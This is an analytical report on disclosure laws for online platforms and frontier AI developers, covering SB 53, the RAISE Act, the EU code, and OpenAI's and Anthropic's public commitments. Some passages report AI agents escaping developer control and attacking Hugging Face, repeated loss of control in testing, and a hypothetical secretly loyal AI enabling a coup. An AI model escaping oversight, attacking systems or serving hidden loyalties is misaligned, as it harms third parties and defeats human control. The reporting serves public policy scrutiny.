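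### Ranking rules for sellers, and their possible repeal

The 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation requires online marketplaces to tell sellers, in their terms, which main parameters determine their ranking and why those parameters matter more than others. Search engines must publish similar information. A marketplace must also disclose any advantage it gives its own products, but it doesn't have to reveal its algorithm.

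The EU's P2B Regulation requires platforms to make disclosures to businesses, which have money at stake and a reason to study the terms. In March 2026, Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands reported in their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus* that some of them had received a notable number of complaints about ranking and about platforms favoring their own products. They argued that disclosure helps authorities detect such favoritism. They gave no figures, and they have an interest in keeping the regulation because repeal would take powers away from their national regulators. Still, the complaints are evidence that some sellers use the rules.

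In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed repealing the whole platform-to-business (P2B) regulation as part of its *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (Göhsl, 2026), the Commission thought newer laws had made most of the regulation redundant. The proposal would keep a few articles until the end of 2032, including the duty to handle sellers' complaints, but not the rules on ranking and favoritism.

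The regulation has not been repealed yet. On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on a position that would repeal parts of it, according to Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Talks on the final text can start only after the European Parliament adopts its own position. In March, EU leaders asked for agreement by the end of the year.

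Repeal would also affect AI indirectly. Göhsl points out that the DMA takes its definitions of search engines and online marketplaces from the 2019 regulation, so legislators would have to write new ones. He thinks the old definitions fit AI badly. A shopping agent that buys from a store's website for its user may need no contract with the store, in which case it does not count as a marketplace. A chatbot that answers only from its training, without linking to websites, may not count as a search engine.

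### Whether disclosure affected platforms' power or revealed their aims

There is no good evidence that any of these disclosures made a platform less powerful. The studies of the DSA database measured the quality of the reporting, not whether platforms lost users, advertisers or political influence because of what they published. Few probably did, because someone who learns that a platform moderates badly can leave, but their friends and customers will mostly still be there. In Brandeis's scheme, by contrast, an unfavorable disclosure lost the banker a sale.

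The disclosures have also revealed little about platforms' goals. After Musk bought Twitter and renamed it X, many Europeans suspected that he was using its recommender system to promote his own political views. The published list of main parameters could not settle the question, because an owner can change the weight of a parameter without changing the list. Officials who want to know why a company ranks posts as it does have to look at its internal records. In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents about the system and ordered it to preserve records of future changes. A year later the Commission widened its investigation to include X's plan to use xAI's Grok to run the recommendations.

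The raw records contain many errors, but they have been better than the narrative reports at showing what platforms did. Outsiders can compare records with one another, and a false entry may show up as a contradiction. Few people would have noticed X's implausible claim about human moderators if it had appeared in a long document about its values. Independent audits are harder to judge on this evidence, partly because auditors check legal compliance and nobody has asked them to examine a platform's strategy.

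Records and written reports are most useful together. Tessa and colleagues needed the risk reports to learn what the platforms had promised to do about the elections, and the database to find signs that the promises had made no visible difference. If an AI company had to publish its strategy along with a few standard figures on access and computing power, readers could use the figures to test the strategy.

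### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot subject to the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI had reported about 159 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission considers ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web.

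Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*) had argued for designating ChatGPT as a search engine in 2023, when it was about to get web access. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites," and web access gave ChatGPT that ability. Grok came under scrutiny by another route in January 2026, when the Commission began investigating X after the chatbot produced sexualized fake images of women and minors.

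OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It will have to assess the risks that ChatGPT poses to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and users' well-being. It will also have to submit to yearly audits and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can also examine the systems behind ChatGPT. Among other dangers, Amodei described the possibility that an AI company might manipulate the millions of people who talk to its models. These rules could help with that, because OpenAI would have to assess the risk of an attempt to influence an election through ChatGPT.

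The public will have to wait longer than the regulators for OpenAI's disclosures. On the schedule that applied to the first platforms, OpenAI would send the Commission its first risk assessment around January 2027. The Commission encourages companies to publish this assessment, but the law doesn't require it. The first audit would be due a year later, and OpenAI would have to publish it and that year's risk assessment by about April 2028. At the current pace, OpenAI will probably have replaced its leading model several times by then.

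The designation also covers only the service that people in Europe use. OpenAI will not have to report how much computing power it keeps for its own research, who controls the company, or what it plans to do with its strongest systems. Concentrated private power is not among the risks the company must assess. A model that OpenAI keeps for internal use has no customers in the EU, so it cannot reach the threshold of 45 million users, however capable it becomes.

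## What the new laws on advanced AI make companies publish

California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules for companies that train the most powerful AI models, whether or not those companies sell shares or run large platforms. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU has a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with its AI Act. Under all of these rules, companies must explain how they would prevent a disaster, but they have to reveal much less about their goals or who controls them.

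### Why California chose publication

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated the largest models to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025.

The argument is that AI companies know far more about their models than anyone else does, and the industry has not agreed on what to publish. If the government sets clear standards and requires publication, consumers, the public and future lawmakers can make better decisions. But companies would be describing themselves, so outsiders also need to be able to check what they write. Bommasani and colleagues therefore wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluators, an approach they called "trust but verify." They based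 it partly on the history of consumer products and energy, where regulators needed companies' expertise but also independent checks of their safety claims.

This is mainly a case for publishing facts about products. The report's examples of missing information are how companies acquire data, keep models safe and secure, and test them before release, and what effects the models have afterward. The examples do not include a company's aims or voting arrangements.

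According to the report, transparency should also help competition. The European research on published accounts gives some reason to doubt this, since larger companies gained the most from what others revealed. California partly avoided this problem by placing the heaviest duties on large companies.

Lawmakers weakened the bill before Newsom signed it in September 2025. An earlier version analyzed by a California State Assembly committee would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also made companies' risk assessments for internal models confidential instead of public.

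### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers," those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of internal use. It must also follow the framework. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

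Every covered developer must also publish a short report when it releases a new model, including facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how much outsiders were involved in them.

SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on a new model only when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party for something other than testing. So Anthropic would not have had to publish a report on Model 2 while it kept the model for internal use. A large developer must, however, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need may read them.

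Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. They don't have to send the full text to anyone, so a California official who suspected that a company was hiding something embarrassing would have to demand it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, regulators receive the complete report and can object to the redactions.

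The whistleblower protections are strong but narrow. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, and who report either a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They protect reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, but not to the press. If the company punishes one of these employees, it must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. An accountant who discovered that executives had reserved the strongest model for themselves would not be covered and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report illegal conduct, and keeping a model for a few executives may not be illegal.

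Protected employees can sue over retaliation, but only the attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaking the disclosure rules. Those penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the year before its listing was about $35 billion, or about $1 million every 15 minutes.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version, which copies much of SB 53, on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The same companies must publish nearly identical frameworks and reports. Several differences favor officials more than the public:

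- Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, against 15 days in California.
- The state must agree to any alternative schedule for the summaries on internal use.
- Penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations.
- Companies pay the costs of the office that supervises them.

The act has no whistleblower protections of its own. But its final text, New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires large developers to tell the state who owns them, which SB 53 does not. A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who did so in the previous five years. A company that is publicly traded or has a publicly traded parent must name only owners of 50% or more.

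The lower threshold would apply to OpenAI, which is still private. The higher one could leave out Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and the seven founders at Anthropic, who have most of the votes at their companies but own much less than half of the stock. The act refers to a 50% "interest" without specifying whether votes count, so both companies could perhaps file an empty list. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, would also not appear on a list of large shareholders.

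It is also unclear whether the public will see these lists of owners. The state must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. That exception would be unnecessary if the state published only company names, which suggests the list will include more, but the act does not require it to include owners. The penalty for not filing, or for filing false information, is $1,000 a day.

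New York has more room than California to add requirements, because its supervising office can write rules for further reporting or publication if they would promote safety and transparency. The state has opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new research center at Binghamton University will help review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The same article describes an Illinois law, also due to take effect in January 2027, that adds the independent audits California dropped.

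### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Meta refused to sign when the code came out, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

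A signatory sends the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a full safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. It has to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It may leave out commercially sensitive information. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of the training data, much like California's AB 2013.

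Yet the confidential reports contain more strategic information than either state requires. A model report must include the principles the company intends the model to follow and how the model should rank them when they conflict, which bears on whom the AI is meant to serve. It must also describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues quote this requirement and object, as they do to SB 53, that it doesn't specify which facts a company has to give. The safety framework must estimate when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now.

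So Europe already collects a limited version of the forecasts that Bostrom wanted companies to share, though the public has no right to read them in full. The AI Act also covers only models placed on the EU market, so a company could keep its most advanced system outside the law by using it only for its own research.

European penalties are much larger than American ones. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. Since the same month, EU whistleblower law has also protected workers in any job, including contractors, who report breaches of the AI Act.

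### Federal bills and the White House accord

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In April 2026, a bipartisan bill proposed requiring the developers of the largest models to publish certain information about how they train them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). The industry had asked for federal transparency rules to avoid following different rules in each state. Information about training would reveal little about the companies' goals.

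The federal government has relied more on promises. On September 29, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump that commits them to "robust internal controls," according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A December Reuters article, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before it is settled what the auditors should check.

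Trump also signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An order can't cancel a state law by itself, but SB 53 explicitly does not apply where federal law overrides it. A weak federal statute that overrode it could therefore leave companies with fewer duties than they have now.

### What the rules cover besides safety

The rules and the accord compare as follows on the four subjects most relevant to concentrated private power:

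| | Goals | Control arrangements | Internal use | Plans for more powerful systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Intended uses of each released model (public) | Internal governance of safety work (public) | General approach to risk (public); risk summaries (confidential) | No specific duty |
| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus a list of large owners filed with the state | Same as SB 53 | No specific duty |
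| EU code | How the company intends each model to behave (officials, with possible public summary) | Who is responsible for managing risk (officials, with possible public summary) | Past and expected use of each model (officials, with possible public summary) | Estimated timing of the next risk tier (officials, with possible public summary) |
| White House accord | No announced duty | Safety teams and outside auditors | No separate duty announced | No announced duty |

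The claim that these laws cover safety and ignore power is therefore mostly right about the two states but somewhat unfair to Europe. In California, the public can learn that a company intends a model for coding and customer service, but has no right to learn what the company itself is trying to achieve, or whose interests come first if safety conflicts with profit. The required description of "internal governance" covers how the company makes sure staff follow the safety framework, so it could be complete without mentioning who appoints the board.

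The reason is how the states define catastrophic risk. Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a single incident must be able to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

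The definition may not cover the plot that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, in which an executive uses secretly loyal AI to take over a government. A model that does exactly what its developer's chief executive wants has not escaped the developer's control, and if the executive directs it closely, it doesn't lack human oversight. The plot might fall under the law if the model helped to build a weapon or killed people on its own initiative, but a bloodless coup probably would not. Less dramatic uses of power, such as manipulating users before an election or denying rivals access to a model, are further outside the definition. Both states also exclude lawful activity of the federal government.

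A company doesn't have to assess dangers that the law leaves out, so they won't appear in its public framework or its confidential summaries to officials. An emergency services office could read every summary it receives about internal use and still not know how many people have access to a company's strongest model.

Pistillo and colleagues found a similar gap in information about the future. Frontier companies expect AI agents to be developing their own successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028, yet they report their progress toward this voluntarily, irregularly and each by its own measures. OpenAI counts days of agent work for each day of human work, and had reached 5.7 by November 2026. Anthropic estimates the share of its research that agents lead, so a reader can't use these figures to rank the two companies. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal standard that companies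 could use in their reports under the state laws. This would fill part of the table's last column without a new statute.

### SB 53's first year

The major AI companies had written safety frameworks before SB 53. The law added a penalty for breaking them, which let the state enforce the companies' published promises. Advocates of publication say a published record needs this kind of enforcement.

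Two disputes soon tested this. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required them only when a model combined advanced hacking skills with an ability to work on its own for long periods, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). OpenAI had also committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and in September the same group complained that the company had not done so for its Astra models, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

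Both complaints came from outsiders who compared a company's public promise with its public conduct, so publication had some of the effects its advocates expect. But the first dispute also shows the weakness of letting companies write the rules they must follow. An ambiguous sentence gave OpenAI a defense, so its lawyers now have a strong reason to prefer ambiguous wording.

In the most serious event of the year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. SB 53 did not cover the attack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The attack did not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes loss of control only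 if it causes death or bodily injury, and generally includes other harm only if it reaches the catastrophic threshold. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

A broader definition might not have produced a faster report, because a company can't report something it hasn't noticed. OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it, days later, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such monitoring would address this problem more directly than another document would.

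Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, relying mainly on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law rather than SB 53, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The older laws let him seek more than fines, the only remedy he can seek under SB 53. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws, so a breach of SB 53 could still become relevant.

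The suit also bears on how well confidential access works. Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. In response to a September subpoena, the office received a little material that was already public, some of the company's blog posts, and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders, according to a passage of the complaint in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report and an independent one, and that it has worked constructively with the state. No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are accurate, a state with the power to compel answers still knew little beyond what was public four months after the attack.

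SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this ban would be hard to enforce. METR, for example, found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast its research was accelerating. To penalize a company for such a statement, the state would have to prove that the speed of research changed the assessment of catastrophic risk, and the company would not be liable if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

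Nobody outside the agencies can tell yet whether companies have filed many confidential reports or almost none, because no official figures have been published. California's first anonymized report on safety incidents is due in January 2027, along with one on whistleblowers. New York's first is due a year later.

### What companies disclose overall

The best general measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, is one of them. The index scores companies on 100 indicators about how they build their models, what the models can do, and how people use them. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, gave these scores:

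| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |

The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall comes from new indicators and newly included companies, but Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Companies were especially secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the effects of their models after release.

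These scores predate SB 53, so they are a baseline for judging it. They suggest that reputation alone was not pushing the most powerful companies toward openness. IBM, which came first by a wide margin, does not compete to build the most capable models. The leading American developers scored between 14 and 46, leaving most of the questions unanswered, and customers still bought from them.

The index is also a poor measure of strategic information. A company could raise its score considerably by describing its data and energy use, and still publish nothing about its plans for its strongest systems or who can overrule its board.

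## Whether companies' published goals are specific, true and kept

Since 2016, the UK has required large companies to publish their tax strategies. Economists have used the rule to compare companies' stated intentions with their later actions. Frontier AI companies have voluntarily published much grander goals, and some of those goals are now old enough to test in the same way.

### Tax strategies in Britain

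The British rule covers businesses with a turnover above £200 million or a balance sheet above £2 billion. Each must explain how it manages tax risk, its attitude to tax planning, how much risk it will accept, and how it deals with the tax authority. A company that publishes nothing faces an initial fine of only £7,500. The government expected the rule to work mainly through public scrutiny, since a company might rather give up aggressive tax planning than describe it.

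Bilicka, Casi and colleagues (2021), in *Tax Strategy Disclosure*, compared 57 listed multinationals that had to publish a tax strategy with 63 smaller ones that did not have to, from 2010 to 2019. Relative to the smaller companies, those required to publish added an average of 2.8 sentences about tax strategy to their annual reports, an increase of about half from their earlier average of 5.3.

The passages also became more generic. Boilerplate, measured as the share of three-word phrases that appeared in at least 5% of that year's documents, rose significantly, while the share of names, places, dates and numbers hardly changed. One company wrote that its policy was "not to enter into any artificial tax avoidance schemes." No company would announce the opposite, and the word "artificial" lets the company decide which schemes count.

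Bilicka and colleagues then checked whether the companies paid more tax, using the cash effective tax rate, which is the tax a company pays divided by its profit before tax. This rate averaged 24.6% in their sample before the reform and did not change significantly for the companies that had to publish. A sample of 120 companies could miss a modest effect, but some of the extra tests pointed toward slightly more avoidance. The companies that had been paying the least, about 12% on average, were the government's main targets. They added a lot of text and boilerplate, but their tax rates did not rise.

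According to *Top publication by Elisa Casi-Eberhard* (2025), an announcement by Casi's university, NHH, the researchers found in the final version of the study that the duty had increased media attention on the companies. But the companies published nothing that readers could check. Casi told the university's magazine that "when the content cannot be verified, there's a risk that it serves as greenwashing," meaning that it makes a company look good without changing what it does (Folkestad, 2025, *Tax disclosure requirements*).

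One encouraging result was that companies with little press coverage before the rule wrote more specific passages after it. Boilerplate grew most among companies the press was already watching, a group that includes frontier AI companies. *UK Tax Strategies* (2026) reviewed selected companies ten years after the rule and found that they still met the formal requirements but treated some of the most important subjects superficially. One was transfer pricing, the prices that a multinational's subsidiaries charge each other, which can move profits to countries with lower taxes.

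### Safety records at American mines

After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress used a section of the Dodd-Frank Act to make mine owners that file reports with the SEC include their safety records in them. The reports had to list serious violations that inspectors had found, proposed fines and deaths. If an inspector declared an imminent danger, the owner had four business days to tell investors. All of this was already on the mine regulator's website, but few people looked there.

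In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. Relative to the second group, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% in the first. Miners in the first group also produced less per hour, which cost the owners about 0.9% of revenue, so the companies seem to have slowed down to work more safely.

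The disaster could have alarmed large listed owners more than small private ones. The researchers therefore compared how the two groups had responded to a 2006 safety law, which also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine, and found no difference. They also found signs of pressure from investors. A company's shares fell by an average of 0.41% around the announcement of an imminent danger, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised to invest responsibly.

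The mine rule worked better than the tax strategy rule mainly because government inspectors produced the facts. They visited each underground mine at least four times a year and wrote the citations, which the owner then had to publish. Owners therefore had to run safer mines to improve their records, while a company could improve its published tax strategy just by rewording it. The mine records were also easy to compare, and they reached shareholders, who could sell immediately.

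A regulator could count the people with access to an AI company's strongest model, much as mine inspectors count violations. The reaction of investors would be harder to reproduce. Investors dislike dangerous mines partly because fines and closures cost money, but they might welcome news that an AI company was keeping its best system for itself, so its share price could rise because of conduct that the public fears. The mine study is therefore good evidence for publishing checked facts, but weaker evidence that investors would punish a company for becoming too powerful.

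### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusually specific promise about strategy. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It also promised to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power."

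Bostrom had argued that rivals would race less if each expected to gain from the other's success, and the promise in OpenAI's charter was close to what he wanted. OpenAI later cited the promise as a safeguard in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns that was supposed to remove the temptation to take catastrophic risks for unlimited profit.

OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits in its 2025 restructuring. It had first proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. It needed the agreement of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, because state attorneys general represent the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. After a year of negotiation, the business became a public benefit corporation, which could raise money more easily, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint its directors.

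That agreement preserved the charter. The new corporation must use the charter's principles to carry out the mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. A committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model even if the company's own rules would allow it.

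These terms gave a published goal more legal force than most have, but outsiders can see only part of them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a campaign that had opposed the original plan, says the safety committee's powers are apparently described in a non-public document from 2024. The nonprofit's right to further shares takes effect only if the share price rises at least tenfold in 15 years, and the company has not disclosed how large that right is. The campaigners worry that the share-price condition gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed. They also note that the nonprofit and the company have almost the same board members, and that the promise to help a rival is missing from the new corporation's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding on the company.

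Six months later, OpenAI published a new set of principles. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that the company would work against AI's tendency to "consolidate power in the hands of the few." The commitment on power is stronger than the charter's but harder to test. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, noticed that the new principles dropped the promise to stop competing. Instead, Altman expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to "collaborate" with governments and other AGI projects until they had solved serious safety problems.

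Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles changed, but he didn't mention the old promise or explain why he had left it out. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guided its work, while the 2018 charter was still on its website. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI would follow the charter or the new principles if a rival pulled ahead. The attorneys general could ask, because senior executives have to meet with their offices at least quarterly, but nobody has to publish the answer.

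It is also impossible to show that OpenAI has broken the promise. Anthropic led one ranking of models in September 2026, and OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so a rival that was ahead might build AGI within the charter's two years. But an automated researcher is not AGI, and OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is close enough, careful enough and aligned with its values.

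### What Musk v. OpenAI revealed

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board three years later. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Greg Brockman, claiming that they had betrayed its founding commitment to remain a nonprofit. The trial, held in Oakland in the spring of 2026, put a founder's private notes into the public record, which no disclosure rule would have done.

In September 2017, while weighing Musk's terms for control of OpenAI, Brockman wrote in his notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge quoted this when she sent the case to trial, according to Fortune (2026). In November, he and Altman assured Musk at a meeting that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that Brockman wrote afterward that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." He apparently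 meant a benefit corporation, which OpenAI's business later became.

The notes are fair evidence that a founder thought about his own wealth and doubted an assurance he had helped to give. They are weaker evidence about OpenAI's goals. Brockman seems to have worried that he might not keep a promise, rather than planned to break it. The notes also date from the year before the charter. Musk had a motive to criticize OpenAI, since by 2024 he owned a competing AI company.

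Still, Brockman gained a great deal from the change. He testified in May that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Desmarais reported in April that OpenAI was worth about $800 billion, which would make Brockman's share just under 4%. New York's new list of AI companies' owners only includes stakes of 5% or more, so it would probably leave him out. A mission statement can be sincere and still omit that its signatories will become some of the richest people in the world if the company grows fast enough.

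The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its word. On May 18, the jury decided that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jurors answered only questions about the three-year time limit, and Musk announced that he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*).

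Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for long-term goals. OpenAI created its commercial arm in 2019 and finished restructuring six years later, and a founder could reasonably have taken a while to conclude that the original plan had been abandoned. Musk could at least argue that he had the right to sue, because he had given the organization money. Most of the people OpenAI promised to benefit can't make that argument and must rely on an attorney general to act for them.

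### Dates for automating AI research

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman announced two OpenAI goals that most companies would probably have kept secret: an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. A state would struggle to force a company to publish such a forecast. OpenAI presumably expected the publicity to help it at least as much as dates at this level of detail would help its rivals.

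OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on September 6, 2026, that the company had met the first target "according to our measurements." It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

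The objection is right about the procedure, but OpenAI did publish figures that readers can examine. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 days of agents' work for each day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers were using agents heavily, but that doesn't prove the work was good, and OpenAI acknowledged that easily gathered figures are often hard to interpret.

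Its data on success were more useful and less flattering. Agents had become better at tasks of several lengths since January, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and work that takes a few days is harder. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, so this doesn't refute the claim, but a reader who imagined an intern working alone for days would be mistaken.

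A company can meet any target on time if it defines the target vaguely enough. For a fairer test, OpenAI would have had to publish its definition, a set of tasks and a passing score in October 2025, and let someone else run the test in September. It can still do this for its March 2028 target. OpenAI argues that companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors. It reserved the right to protect proprietary information, but defenders of secrecy would not have predicted that a leading company would ask for a duty to publish strategic information.

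The same post also shows why a promise to slow down can be hard to check. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, on its latest models intended for release. In August it placed extra security restrictions on its Astra model, and over the following week the computing power for work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, whose gains made up about 85% of the loss, so the total for reinforcement learning hardly changed. A company could therefore train almost as much as before while truthfully announcing that it had restricted its most dangerous model, and outsiders could see this only from figures like these.

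### Anthropic's pledges to slow down

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei pledged that the company would take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing new models to be sure they were safe and people could control them, and that it would not give in to business or political pressure, Hindustan Times reported. He did not make the pledge conditional on what competitors did.

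Investors had read something different in the prospectus, where Anthropic made most of its proposals for a slower pace depend on the whole industry, as thezvi noted. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Amodei promised to wait until the company had confidence in its systems, and it would not have to wait if it was already confident. But someone who read only the pledge would expect Anthropic to stop alone if necessary, which the prospectus would not lead them to expect.

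When Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025, about a week before it released a model that needed stronger protection, it narrowed the policy's security standard so that it no longer had to defend the model against its own most sophisticated insiders.

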